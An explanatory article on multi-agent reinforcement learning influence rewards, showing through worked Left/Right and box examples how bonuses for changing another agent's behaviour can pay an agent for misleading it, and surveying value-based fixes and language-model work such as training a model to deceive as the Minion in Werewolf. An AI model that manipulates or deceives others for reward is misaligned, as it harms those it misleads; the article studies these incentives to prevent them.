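# Rewarding AI agents only for influence that benefits the agents they influence

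## What an influence reward pays for

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error: the program acts, receives a reward (a number that scores the result), and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs learn side by side in one environment, and each one's reward depends partly on what the others do. This makes cooperation hard to learn, because a program that helps the group may get no reward for it, or get the reward too late for training to connect it to the helpful action. One remedy is to give a program a bonus whenever its behaviour changes what another program does. The usual bonus is the same size whether the change leaves the other program better or worse off, and researchers have proposed several ways to fix this.

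### Agents, rewards and values

An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Its *policy* gives the probability that it will choose each available action in each situation. After every step, the environment gives the agent a *reward*, which may be zero or negative, and the *return* is the total of these rewards over time. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor γ, slightly below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps from now counts for about 37% as much as the same reward now.

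The *value* of a state is the return that the agent can expect from that state onward:

V(s) = the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. A single reward measures how the agent is doing at this moment, while the value, in the terms of the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), represents performance in the long run. An agent that walks away from food to open a gate gives up reward now and may still be heading for a state of higher value.

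When there are several agents, each has its own value function, which depends on every agent's policy. If one agent changes its behavior, another agent's value can fall even though the second agent still behaves the same way. These values cannot be calculated exactly except in small games, so in practice a neural network learns to estimate them from experience.

### Two games about apples

The first tests of the influence reward used *sequential social dilemmas*, which are games played over many steps where each agent can gain by acting selfishly but the group does badly if everyone does. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) defines these dilemmas for any number of players. It divides policies into cooperating and defecting ones. Universal cooperation must give each player a higher reward than universal defection does,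 and a higher reward than a cooperator gets when defectors exploit it. Defecting must also earn a player more than cooperating does when few others cooperate (fear) or when most others do (greed).

In *Cleanup*, five agents on a grid collect apples from a field, each worth one point of reward. Some distance away, waste builds up in a body of water that feeds the field. Apples grow more slowly as waste increases, and past a certain level they stop growing. Each round begins just past that level, so no apples grow until an agent cleans up some of the waste. Cleaning earns no reward, and the agents in the field collect the apples that grow as a result.

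*Harvest* starts with apples on the ground. They grow back faster when more apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare never recovers. Each agent does best in the short run by picking as fast as it can.

Hughes and colleagues checked that both games are dilemmas by comparing what cooperators and defectors earned. They trained agents after removing some agents' ability to clean in Cleanup and barring some from picking in sparse areas in Harvest. Cleanup is still a common test, for example in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026).

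### The formula

The influence reward that later work builds on comes from Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Call the agent that receives the bonus K, the *influencer*, and the agent whose behaviour changes J, the *influenced agent*. At each step

K's total reward = α × e + β × c

where e is what K earns from the environment (apples, in these games), c is the influence reward, and α and β are weights that the designer sets.

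To compute c, the training process compares two sets of probabilities for J's next action. One is J's policy given what K actually did. The other is J's policy averaged over all the actions K might have taken, each weighted by how likely K was to take it. This average describes how J would behave if it had no idea what K had done. The influence reward is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the first from the second:

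c = the sum, over J's possible actions a, of p(a given K's action) × ln [ p(a given K's action) / p(a on average) ]

If K affects several agents, it collects the sum over all of them.

KL divergence measures how far one set of probabilities departs from another. Here, it is the extra surprise, on average, for an observer who predicts J's moves from the averaged probabilities while J is responding to K. It is zero when K's action makes no difference to J. With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, about 1.44 bits.

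The average of c over K's actions is the mutual information between K's actions and J's, which measures how much an observer can learn about one agent's action by seeing the other's. Training on c therefore pushes K to make J's actions depend as strongly as possible on its own.

The calculation requires access to J's policy and, in its basic form, requires K to move before J, but it does not require J's rewards. Jaques and colleagues consider this a main advantage. Earlier methods for getting agents to cooperate often assumed that agents could see one another's rewards, which Jaques and colleagues call unrealistic. In a later experiment, they also removed the need for access to J's policy by having each agent learn to predict the others' actions from watching them and compute its own bonus from those predictions.

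### Two signals with the same bonus

In a small example, J must choose Left or Right. J receives a reward of 10 for Left and 0 for Right, but has not yet learned this. K first sends a signal, "Left" or "Right" with equal probability, and J follows it with probability 0.9.

Averaged over K's two signals, J goes Left with probability 0.5. When K signals "Left", that probability rises to 0.9, and K's influence reward is

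0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

When K signals "Right", the same two terms appear in the opposite order and the sum is again 0.368.

| K's signal | Probability that J goes Left | J's expected payoff | K's influence reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" | 0.9 | 9 | 0.368 nats |
| "Right" | 0.1 | 1 | 0.368 nats |

J would expect 5 without knowing the signal, so one signal raises J's expected payoff by 4 and the other lowers it by 4. The calculation of c does not use the payoffs of 10 and 0, so K would still earn 0.368 for sending J to Right if J lost a thousand points there instead of getting 0.

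Since the influence bonus is the same for both signals, K's environmental reward determines which one K learns to prefer. If K shares J's winnings, it will learn to signal "Left". If K can instead pick up the 10 that J leaves behind, it will learn to signal "Right", and will also receive the influence reward.

When K already behaves well, the formula gives it a larger bonus for its rare unhelpful signals than for its usual helpful ones. Suppose K signals "Left" nine times in ten. J's average probability of going Left is then 0.82, and the "Left" signal barely changes it, so K earns only 0.025 nats for "Left". It earns 1.238 for "Right", about fifty times as much. If K always signalled "Left", it would earn no bonus, because J's behaviour would never depart from its average. K's expected bonus is highest when it sends the two signals equally often, which leaves J with 5 on average, the same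 as tossing a coin.

The outcome is better if the side that yields the payoff changes from round to round and only K can see which it is. K can then vary its signals while always telling the truth, so it earns the full bonus and J gets an expected payoff of 9. Much of the case for influence rewards rests on situations like this, where K has information that J lacks. But K would earn the same 0.368 by lying every time, as long as J kept following its signals.

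### The first experiment

Jaques and colleagues ran their first test in Cleanup and Harvest with five agents, each learning from images of the game. The agents used A3C, a standard learning algorithm at the time that trains a policy and a value estimate together. The researchers compared groups containing influencers with groups of plain A3C agents, and with groups whose members could see one another's actions but got no bonus for influence. The last comparison was important because agents might do better simply from knowing more about each other. The researchers searched over settings, including the number of influencers, and ran the best setting for each kind of group five times with different random seeds.

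The groups with influencers earned roughly twice as much as the plain ones. Total reward rose from 89 to 190 in Cleanup, where the best setting had one influencer, and from 485 to 1,073 in Harvest, where the best setting had three. Letting agents see others' actions without giving them the bonus also raised total reward, but by less.

Some details complicate these 2018 results. Instead of KL divergence, the best Cleanup runs used a symmetric relative of it, and the best Harvest runs used a measure based on the single action J took. In the best Cleanup setting, J also received the influence reward, which gave J a reason to respond to K apart from apples. In Harvest, the researchers followed Hughes and colleagues in discarding any seed in which one agent never learned to pick apples. They had good reason to, since an agent that picks nothing leaves more for the rest and raises the group's total.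 But because the total can rise when one agent gets nothing, group reward is a poor guide to whether any particular agent is better off. Groups with influencers still came out ahead when the researchers multiplied the totals by a measure of equality. This is some reassurance about how the apples were shared, though it does not isolate what J gained or lost from K's influence.

The best evidence that the influence was helpful comes from watching the agents play. In one Cleanup run, the lone influencer moved only when it was going after an apple, so an agent that couldn't see the apples could learn about them from the influencer's movements. At one moment of high influence, the influencer set off towards an apple outside another agent's field of view, and that agent's planned actions changed. This is the favourable version of the Left/Right example. The influencer (K) knew something the other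 agent (J) did not, and its movements were a reliable signal because it wanted the apple itself.

Jaques and colleagues wrote that whether the bonus produces cooperation may depend on the environment, the task and the balance between the two weights, and that "it may be possible to influence another agent in a non-cooperative way". They thought influence through messages, which J is free to ignore, would avoid this problem. In another small test, the influential act was letting a trapped agent out of a box, so it also happened to help that agent.

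Later experiments in the same two games found less benefit. *Social curiosity in deep multi-agent reinforcement learning*, a master's thesis (Heemskerk, 2020), replaced A3C with a newer algorithm and found no conclusive effect from bonuses of this general kind, but it didn't tune the settings. *From Centralized to Self-Supervised* (Xiang, Cross and colleagues, 2023) did tune them, and rewarded all five agents for influence. In Cleanup, these agents did only marginally better than agents with no bonus, and about as well as agents given a curiosity bonus for encountering things they failed to predict. Neither result refutes the original finding. Xiang and colleagues trained for at most a million steps, whereas Jaques and colleagues took between 20 and 350 million just to raise the weight on influence to its full level. Still, the bonus appears to double group reward only under particular conditions.

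### Influence that hurts

Later papers give examples in which the warning comes true. *PMIC* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) uses a game in which two agents must agree on which of three targets to rescue. The team gains 11 if they meet at the best target, and 7 or 5 if they meet at one of the others. If one agent goes to the best target and the other to the second best, the team loses 30. Agents trained to maximise mutual information settled on the poorer targets more often than agents trained with the paper's proposed correction. Their behaviour was at least as closely linked at the poorer targets as at the best one, and the pressure to maintain that link made the poorer targets harder to leave. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sketches a hunting game in which one agent strongly changes a teammate's route and spoils the capture. In both examples the team shares one reward, so the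 influencer also loses when its influence harms the team. Where interests differ, the bonus gives K no reason to avoid harming others. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) describes the bonus as rewarding an agent for affecting others "regardless of whether this benefits itself or its targets".

Researchers now apply rewards of this family to language models, where the two kinds of influence are easy to tell apart. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, trained models to play the Minion in One Night Werewolf, a game of hidden roles that ends in a vote. The Minion knows who the Werewolf is and wins if the Werewolf does. Its reward was higher when the other players voted for an innocent target the Minion had chosen and didn't vote for the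 Werewolf. All five models improved. For the one that improved most, the rate of votes for the chosen target rose by 28.7% over training, and the Werewolf side's win rate by 48.0%. Villagers who followed the Minion's advice were helping their own side lose. The Minion's role requires deception, though, and unlike the reward of Jaques and colleagues, this one specifies how the other players' behavior should change. In a second game, Avalon, Zhang and colleagues came closer to the original idea. The other players voted once without the trained model's message and again after reading it, and part of the reward depended on how many votes moved the intended way.

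*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, describes a reward for influence that benefits the agents influenced. The game is modelled on Among Us, where a crew must identify a hidden imposter. A crew member's message earned more the further it moved the rest of the crew towards suspecting the true imposter, and crews trained this way won twice as often as crews trained by ordinary reinforcement learning. The reward worked in the crew's favour because the designers knew who the imposter was during training and knew that every crew member gains from identifying the imposter. The method used by Jaques and colleagues did not need either piece of information.

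In the Left/Right example, the equivalent information is that Left gives J a payoff of 10. A designer who knows this can reward K for signalling "Left" and give it nothing for signalling "Right". In most games, no one has such a list of right answers. J's payoff depends on what many agents do over many steps, and the training process has only an estimate of how well J is doing. Can the bonus still be restricted to the first kind of signal, and what must the designer know about J to do it?

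## Paying for gains in the influenced agent's value

A designer could extend the influence reward to account for whether J ends up better or worse off. In the Left/Right example, if the designer could measure the change in J's expected payoff, its sign would be enough to tell the two signals apart.

### Manipulation as influence that leaves the target worse off

Ward (2022), in *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios*, defines manipulation by the sign of the influence's effect on the influenced agent's utility. The definition assumes a game in which every player is playing its best response to the others. Player K has an *influence incentive* over player J's action if J would have acted differently had K played some worse policy, however the other players then responded. Ward calls this a manipulation incentive if the influence lowers J's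 utility and a cooperation incentive if it raises it. K need not be trying to change J's action, since side effects of K's policy count too.

An earlier definition of manipulation, in *Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* (Ward, 2021), required only that K gain from controlling J's decision and that K be able to affect J's reward, whether by raising or lowering it. A mountain guide paid for getting hikers down safely meets both conditions, so this definition would count good advice as manipulation.

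The conference version of the 2022 work (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli) describes a case where a threat causes the harm. Two teams, each with a human and an AI assistant, are producing two types of vaccine. A team's reward is θ × N₁ + (1 − θ) × N₂, where N₁ and N₂ are the numbers produced of each type and θ, between 0 and 1, is how strongly that team's human favours type one. The assistants have to infer θ from what the humans tell them. They can then make 90 vaccines of one type, or 50 of each. One assistant can threaten to destroy all the vaccines. Once the threat exists, the human on the other team does best to give in and offer no honest feedback, but that human would have been better off without the threat. So J's choice to go along doesn't show that J gained, because that depends on what J's outcome is compared with.

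Their remedy is to have each assistant assume that the two humans want nearly the same thing. A human prefers 90 of type one to 50 of each only if 90θ is more than 50, which means θ is above 5/9. If the humans favour different types but their θs lie within 1/18 of each other, neither θ can be more than 1/18 from one half, so both humans do best with 50 of each. The assistant then has more to gain from hearing the other human than from silencing them. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Ward's post that the effect would be temporary, because an assistant that has learned all it can from a human loses this reason to leave the human alone. He also argued there that, under the definition, almost all communication to groups is manipulative, since some listener nearly always ends up worse off.

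Jaques and colleagues had suggested something similar in the conclusion of their influence paper, writing that agents could develop "a form of 'empathy'" by simulating how their actions affect another agent's value function. They didn't build this, and it would have meant giving up their method's advantage of not needing J's rewards.

An early attempt at computing empathy, *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019), has the learning agent imagine swapping places with the other agent and estimate the value of that situation from its own past experience. The agent then maximises a weighted average of its own value and this imagined value. But the imagined value measures how well J is doing, so an agent near a lucky J scores well without having done anything. To reward K for its influence, the training process has to isolate the change that K made.

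### The Value of Interaction

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration*, proposed a measure of that change, which they call the *Value of Interaction* (VoI). It uses *action values*. J's action value, written Q_J, is the return J can expect if the agents take particular actions now and follow their policies afterwards. For two agents,

VoI = the average, over the course of play, of [ Q_J given both agents' states and actions − Q_J given only J's own state and action ]

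The quantity after the minus sign averages over where K tends to be, and what K tends to do, when J is in that state and takes that action. Wang and colleagues then split the difference into an immediate part and a future part:

immediate = J's reward now − J's average reward for that action in that state

future = γ × [ 1 − p(J's next state, ignoring K) / p(J's next state, given K) ] × V_J(next state)

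Suppose K stands on a switch that holds a door open, and J walks through. J is certain to get through with K on the switch, but across all of K's past positions when J tried the door, J got through one time in 20. The bracket is 1 − 0.05 = 0.95, so K gets credit for 95% of the discounted value of J's new position. If J could have walked through regardless of K, the ratio would be 1 and K would get nothing.

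*Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) turns VoI into a score for a single action, called *value influence*. The score for K's action is J's action value given what everyone did, minus the average of that value over the actions K might have taken, weighted by how likely K was to take each. The COMA algorithm uses the same calculation to judge an agent's action by that agent's own return, while value influence uses another agent's return. Zhou and colleagues trained agents that use value influence to repay help with help and harm with harm, so these agents sometimes earn a bonus for hurting J.

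The formula that Wang and colleagues trained on is less faithful to the idea than their definition. They could leave J's average reward out of the immediate part, because subtracting it doesn't change the average direction of K's policy updates. The future part has a bigger problem, because it can reward K more for leaving J worse off. Say K pulls a lever that sends J either to a room worth 10 or to a room worth 1, and K has been choosing the good room 95% of the time. Ignoring the discount, K gets (1 − 0.95) × 10 = 0.5 for the good room and (1 − 0.05) × 1 = 0.95 for the bad one. A true difference would subtract J's average of 9.55 from the value of each room, and so give K +0.45 for the good room and −8.55 for the bad one.

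The sum omits the loss because the ratio is computed only for the state that J reached. When K's action fully determines J's next state, the better state that J missed never enters the sum, and the future part can't be negative unless J's value is. The future part also grows as K's action becomes rarer, as KL divergence does, which is why the bad room gives a larger reward here. If some chance remains and J occasionally reaches the good room anyway, large negative terms on those occasions restore the balance on average.

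Wang and colleagues also tried the direct method of learning two action values, one with K's state and action as inputs and one without, and subtracting them. The difference would have the right sign in the lever example. They preferred the ratio because they expected it to give more accurate estimates, and their experiments support this in at least one task.

### What the experiments tested

Wang and colleagues designed VoI for exploration. A team that rarely earns a reward learns almost nothing, so they wanted agents to seek out places where one agent can open up new possibilities for another. They added a curiosity bonus to each agent's reward, which is largest for states the agent has seldom visited and shrinks with each visit. J's value in the formulas above includes J's curiosity bonus, so early in training K earns credit largely for leading J somewhere new, and only later for leading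 J to a reward. They called this method *exploration via decision-theoretic influence*, or EDTI. They compared EDTI with EITI, a variant that uses mutual information and counts any effect K has on J's movements, regardless of its value to J.

In the task called *pass*, two agents start in one room of a 30-by-30 maze and earn a team reward of 1,000 if both reach the other room. The door opens only while an agent stands on one of two switches, so each agent must in turn hold it open for the other. Both EDTI and EITI learned this, and EITI was faster because EDTI first has to learn a value function for the other agent. Three other methods failed to learn it. They were the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues with curiosity added, the plain subtraction of two learned action values, and the addition of J's curiosity and value to K's reward with no comparison. Wang and colleagues found that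 this last reward was noisy, since it rose and fell with J's own exploring as well as with K's actions. That is some evidence for rewarding K for changes in J's value rather than for its level.

*Secret-room* comes closest to testing whether value can be used to distinguish good influence from the rest. One switch opens three doors, each leading to a room with a second switch for that door, and only one of the rooms holds the reward. After 7,400 training updates, the EITI agents still treated the three doors alike. The EDTI agents also did so at first, but as curiosity faded, their bonus concentrated on the switches for the door that led to the reward, and they outperformed the EITI agents. The other two doors did not harm J, though, so the experiment shows that a value-based bonus can separate useful influence from useless influence, which is easier than separating it from harmful influence.

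In the other tasks, the agents had to push a box too heavy for one of them, or hunt a beast that could beat either agent alone. EDTI and EITI also did well on these, over five random seeds per method. But every task was fully cooperative, with one reward shared by all agents, so K had nothing to gain from misleading J. The experiments therefore could not have shown whether VoI prevents manipulation, and Wang and colleagues didn't set out to measure that. The same goes for *Influence-Based Reinforcement Learning for Intrinsically-Motivated Agents* (2021), which estimates K's effect on its co-players' action values so that they can reach their goals faster.

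### Three terms in one reward

Kölle, Tochtermann and colleagues (2025), in *PIMAEX*, put several of these ideas side by side in one bonus. With a weight w on each term, K earns, for every other agent J,

w₁ × influence + w₂ × influence × J's reward + w₃ × (J's value given what K did − J's value averaged over what K might have done)

The influence term is the kind of bonus Jaques and colleagues used. The product term multiplies that bonus by what J is earning, and the difference term is a form of value influence. A designer can switch off any of these terms by setting its weight to zero, which makes PIMAEX convenient for comparing them.

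PIMAEX, short for Peer-Incentivized Multi-Agent Exploration, also aims to encourage exploration. The agents influence one another through a communication channel. Kölle and colleagues tested them in their own environment, *Consume/Explore*, where agents see only part of what is going on and the rewards are deceptive. Consuming what is already available looks attractive, but an agent that settles for it misses the larger returns from exploring. They used three random seeds and 600 evaluation episodes, and report that agents with the PIMAEX reward did better than agents without it. They give the returns only as graphs, and three seeds is few for comparing learning algorithms, whose results often vary a good deal from seed to seed.

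The settings of the best agent that used the product term matter more here than the size of the gain, because both the product and the difference term counted only J's curiosity reward. K therefore earned a bonus for helping J find novel situations, regardless of what J earned from the environment. K would have earned this bonus even for luring J away from a good supply towards something new but worthless. Kölle and colleagues didn't test for manipulation either, so it's still unknown whether the difference term discourages it in a trained agent. A reader can check the arithmetic of the terms on a small case.

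### Why multiplying by J's reward doesn't work

In a variant of the Left/Right example, Right gives J a reward of 1 instead of 0, so J always earns something. K sends each signal half the time, and J follows it with probability 0.9. J's expected reward is 9.1 after "Left", 1.9 after "Right", and 5.5 without knowing the signal. K can also stay silent, in which case J still chooses each side half the time.

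| What K does | J's expected payoff | Influence alone | Influence × J's reward | Difference in J's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signals "Left" | 9.1 | 0.368 | 3.35 | +3.6 |
| Signals "Right" | 1.9 | 0.368 | 0.70 | −3.6 |
| Stays silent | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The product gives K a reward of about 0.70 (0.368 × 1.9) for a signal that leaves J 3.6 worse off. K's reward for "Left" is higher, so a K with no other interests would learn to send that. But a K that must choose between misleading J and keeping quiet gets more reward by misleading it. The product can't be negative when J's rewards are positive, because KL divergence is never negative.

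Even the preference for "Left" disappears once K is mostly helpful. If K signals "Left" nine times in ten, the influence reward is again 0.025 for "Left" and 1.238 for "Right". Multiplying by J's payoffs gives 0.23 for "Left" and 2.35 for "Right", so K earns about ten times as much for "Right", the harmful signal. The difference term, with J's average at 8.38, gives +0.72 for "Left" and −6.48 for "Right".

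The product also depends on where the designer sets the zero point of J's payoffs. Subtracting 10 from both payoffs makes Left worth 0 and Right worth −9, but J's choice is the same because Left is still better by 9. J's expected payoff after "Left" is now −0.9, so the product penalizes K by 0.33 for giving the best advice it could. The difference term avoids this problem because a constant added to all of J's payoffs cancels out.

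Kölle and colleagues may have avoided part of this problem. Their best agent with the product term measured influence by *pointwise mutual information*, which is ln [ p(J's actual action given K's) / p(that action on average) ]. Unlike KL divergence, this is negative when J does something that K's action made less likely. In the example, suppose the two signals are equally frequent and K signals "Right". J goes Right nine times in ten, which earns K 0.588 × 1, and Left one time in ten, which loses K 1.609 × 10. The average is −1.08, which has the correct sign. This is partly luck, because if the reward for Right is 5, the "Right" signal lowers J's expected reward from 7.5 to 5.5 and still earns K an average of +1.04. The sign is wrong for any Right reward between about 3 and 10. Influence multiplied by J's reward measures whether K steered J towards rewarding actions, but the designer needs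 to know whether J had better ones available.

### Differences and gates

A signed difference rewards K in proportion to what J gained, without measuring behavioural influence. It has the right sign in every version of the example above, and it penalises K for J's losses unless the designer clips it at zero. K's incentive scales with how much J could gain or lose, so K will work hard to influence J when the stakes are high and ignore J otherwise.

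A designer can also gate the original influence reward, so that K receives the KL bonus if J's value rose and nothing if it fell. In the table, this gives K 0.368 for "Left" and 0 for "Right". The designer only has to estimate the sign of the change in J's value, which seems easier than estimating its size. But the reward doesn't depend on how much J gains, so once J is slightly better off, K has an incentive to push J's behaviour as far from its average as it can.

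The gate also works poorly when estimates are noisy. Suppose K's influence lowers J's value by 0.1, and the training process's estimate of the change has random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The estimate will be positive about 46% of the time. Under the difference form, the errors cancel over many steps and K loses 0.1 on average. Under the gate, K receives its bonus 46% of the time and no penalty otherwise, so on average it is rewarded for mildly harmful influence.

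The closest thing to a gate that researchers have tested comes from a separate line of work, in which agents send each other rewards. *Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (2026) describes Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), in which each agent checks at every step whether its situation is improving, for example by comparing its present reward with its average for the episode. If the comparison isn't negative, the agent sends its neighbours a token, which adds a fixed amount to their reward. Each neighbour then checks whether its own situation is improving, counting the token, and sends back a positive token if it is and a negative one if not.

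K receives the token when J is doing at least as well as usual, but J's check doesn't test whether K caused this. K receives the token whether it helped J or was just nearby when J got lucky, and it may receive nothing for an effect that shows up late. The token's fixed size is also a problem. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) found that the tokens need careful selection, and got better results by having agents agree on a size. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) replaces the fixed token with a variable one. An agent that passes the check sends its current reward, and its neighbour responds with the difference between that reward and the neighbour's own recent average. This compares J with K, whereas value influence compares J with how J would otherwise have done.

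Researchers have tried similar conditions when training language models, usually with truth as a proxy for the listener's welfare. *MAPoRL* (2025) trains models to answer questions by discussing them with one another. It gives a model a bonus for persuading the others when its own answer is correct, and another for giving a wrong answer that leads the others to better ones. Correctness is a fair proxy for benefit when every model is trying to answer correctly. *ToMAP* (2025) trains a persuader on the change in its listener's agreement with a claim, measured before and after each message. This reward is also a signed difference, but its sign depends on which claim the persuader was arguing for, so the persuader can be rewarded equally for informing the listener and for misleading it. Zhang and colleagues warn more generally that rewarding persuasion may increase influence without making the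 resulting beliefs any truer.

### Advice and gifts

K can raise J's value by changing what J does, as with an honest signal, or by changing J's circumstances without changing what J does, as when K hands J an apple. The formulas differ in which of these they count.

The KL influence reward is zero for the apple because J's action probabilities haven't changed, and it stays zero when multiplied by J's reward or passed through a gate. Ward's cooperation incentive also excludes the apple, since it requires influence over J's action. A difference in J's total value includes both direct benefits, like the apple, and benefits that come from changing J's action. VoI mostly rewards direct benefits. It compares J's prospects with and without K for the same current action by J, so if K's signal arrives as J chooses and only changes which action J picks, VoI is zero for both "Left" and "Right". Value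 influence as Zhou and colleagues define it also holds the other agents' current actions fixed. Both measures do register advice that arrives a step earlier and becomes part of the situation J acts in, because J's value from then on reflects what it will do with the advice. In PIMAEX, influence travels by message, and a message has no direct effect on J's supplies, so the difference term measures only the value of the advice.

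The distinction matters when K can do both at once. Suppose that "Left" comes with nothing, as before, but K now attaches a gift of 9 points to the signal "Right". J expects 1.9 + 9 = 10.9 after "Right" and 9.1 after "Left", so its average is 10 and the misleading signal registers as a gain of 0.9. A gate on J's total value therefore opens, and K receives its full influence reward of 0.368 for sending J the wrong way. J would have been better off still with the gift and no signal, and the reward is for the signal, although one could argue that no harm was done because J came out ahead of its average.

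To separate the two, the training process can hold K's gift fixed and compare J's influenced choices with its average ones:

benefit through J's choices = the sum, over J's actions a, of [ p(a given K's action) − p(a on average) ] × Q_J(a, K's action)

For "Right" with the gift, this is (0.1 − 0.5) × 19 + (0.9 − 0.5) × 10 = −3.6, the same loss as without the gift, so a gate that used this value would stay shut. The remaining +4.5 of the total is the direct effect of K's gift.

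In games like Cleanup, a bonus based only on changes in J's choices would give K little reward for cleaning, the most useful thing it can do. Cleaning helps the other agents without changing their behaviour much, since they may go on picking apples as before. A bonus based on the difference in J's total value would reward K for the full benefit to J, but it requires J's action value for every combination of J's and K's actions, including ones that neither agent has tried much.

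## Choosing the baseline against which benefit is measured

The training process needs a baseline to measure whether J gained. The difference term uses the value J could expect on average, given K's habits, but a designer could choose a different baseline. Depending on the choice, K may learn to help J, or to harm J first so that it can earn a bonus for helping afterwards.

### A box that K can open or lock

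Jaques and colleagues ran a small test of their influence reward in which one agent starts out trapped in a box. The other agent can open the box, or ignore it and eat apples, which never run out. An agent rewarded only for eating apples opened the box in 0% of runs. An agent trained with the influence reward opened it in 88% of runs, usually within the first few steps, and its influence reward spiked when it did.

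Letting J out was the only big change that K could make to J's behaviour. Suppose that K can also lock the box with J inside. That changes J's behaviour too, so K could earn an influence reward either way, and the designer needs a benefit condition to separate the two acts. Let J's value be 10 when J is free and 2 when J is shut in. There are four obvious baselines for judging what K did:

- *K's average behaviour*: J's expected value when K acts as it usually does in that situation. Value influence uses this baseline.
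- *K doing nothing*: J's value if K had stayed idle.
- *The initial state*: J's value when the episode began.
- *Entitlement*: a level of value that the designer decides J is owed.

The scores below assume that K leaves the box open half the time, so that J's average is 6, and that J is entitled to be free.

| What K does | K's average | K doing nothing | Initial state | Entitlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
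| J starts in the box, K opens it | +4 | +8 | +8 | 0 |
| J starts in the box, K leaves it shut | −4 | 0 | 0 | −8 |
| J starts free, K locks J in | −4 | −8 | −8 | −8 |
| K lets J out after locking J in | +4 | 0 or +8 | 0 | 0 |

The last "doing nothing" score depends on when we imagine K starting to do nothing. If K had done nothing from the start, J would never have been in the box, so letting J out is worth 0. If K had done nothing only in the latest step, J would still be inside, so letting J out is worth 8.

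K's credit for opening the box differs from column to column, but in every column opening scores 8 more than leaving the box shut, and a learning algorithm responds to that gap. So if the bonus counts J's losses as well as its gains, and K can't change the baseline, the choice of baseline doesn't affect which act K learns to prefer.

The choice of baseline matters once the designer clips the bonus, rewarding K for J's gains without penalizing it for J's losses. This is the literal reading of "reward K only when J benefits". With a clipped bonus and the entitlement baseline, K gets 0 whether it opens the box or leaves J inside, so it has no reason to open the box. The choice also matters when K can move the baseline, and K's own average is the easiest baseline to move.

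### When K's habits set the baseline

In the original Left/Right example, J expects 9 after the signal "Left" and 1 after "Right". If K signals "Left" with probability p, J's average is 9p + 1 × (1 − p), or 1 + 8p. Measured against that average,

J's gain from "Left" = 9 − (1 + 8p) = 8(1 − p)

J's loss from "Right" = (1 + 8p) − 1 = 8p

With clipping, K receives a bonus of 8(1 − p) each time it signals "Left" and none when it signals "Right", so the bonus averages 8p(1 − p). This average is highest, at 2, when K misleads J half the time. It falls to 0.72 at p = 0.9 and to zero if K always helps, even though always helping gives J the highest expected payoff.

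Whether K acts on this apparent incentive to mislead J depends on how K learns. Most algorithms in this field use *policy gradients*, which make an action more likely if it earned more than the alternatives did. Each update treats the baseline as fixed. "Left" earns 8(1 − p) and "Right" earns 0, so the update raises p. Training then recalculates the baseline, and the bonus for "Left" shrinks but stays above zero until p reaches 1. K therefore keeps learning to help, even though its average bonus falls once p passes 0.5. Zhou and colleagues update their baseline only periodically, which lets them ignore its gradient in this way.

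The average bonus changes with p at a rate of 8(1 − p) if the baseline is frozen and 8(1 − 2p) if the baseline can move. The second rate is positive when p is below 0.5 and negative when p is above it, so a method that ranks whole policies by the bonus they collect, such as an evolutionary search, would settle on misleading J half the time. A designer who ran many training runs and kept the one with the highest bonus would settle on the same policy.

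Even with a frozen baseline, clipping can let K gain from misleading J. Suppose that K can pick up the 10 that J leaves behind. K then expects 9 from the environment after "Right" and 1 after "Left", so it gains 8 by misleading J. If the bonus has a weight of 2, the clipped version gives K 16(1 − p) for "Left", which equals that gain at p = 0.5. If p rises, the bonus is smaller than the gain and K shifts toward "Right". If p falls, the bonus is larger and K shifts back toward "Left". K therefore settles at misleading J half the time, as long as J keeps following the signals. A signed bonus with the same weight adds 16(1 − p) for "Left" and subtracts 16p for "Right". The difference is 16 for every p, which exceeds the gain of 8, so K learns to signal "Left" every time.

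The result changes if the paying side varies from round to round and only K can see which side it is. Let q be the probability that K tells the truth. If the baseline averages over what K would do *given what K sees*, J's average is 1 + 8q, and the clipped bonus again averages 8q(1 − q), which is zero for an honest K. The influence formula of Jaques and colleagues weights K's possible actions by how likely they are *given what J sees*. J can't see which side pays, so the two signals are equally likely given what J sees. If a designer applied those weights to J's value, the baseline would be J's average under a random signal, which is 5. Each true signal would then score +4 and each false one −4. The clipped bonus would average 4q, so K would earn most by always telling the truth.

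Both versions measure J's benefit against a baseline of K's average behaviour. Once K is reliably honest, the first version stops crediting K for its honesty, while the second still credits K for giving J information it lacks.

### What would have happened without K

Research on *side effects*, the unwanted changes an agent makes to its surroundings while doing a task, has tested the initial-state and doing-nothing baselines. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) penalized an agent for leaving the world different from a baseline. They preferred to measure this difference by how much harder it had become for the agent to reach other possible states. This doesn't measure anyone's welfare, but the problems they found with the baselines also apply to measuring benefit.

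In one small grid game, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry human, who eats it when it arrives. The agent has to reach a goal square, and touching the dish doesn't slow it down. When the baseline was the initial state, in which the sushi still existed, the agent took the dish off the belt. It had learned to prevent a change it wasn't responsible for, which Krakovna and colleagues call *interference*.

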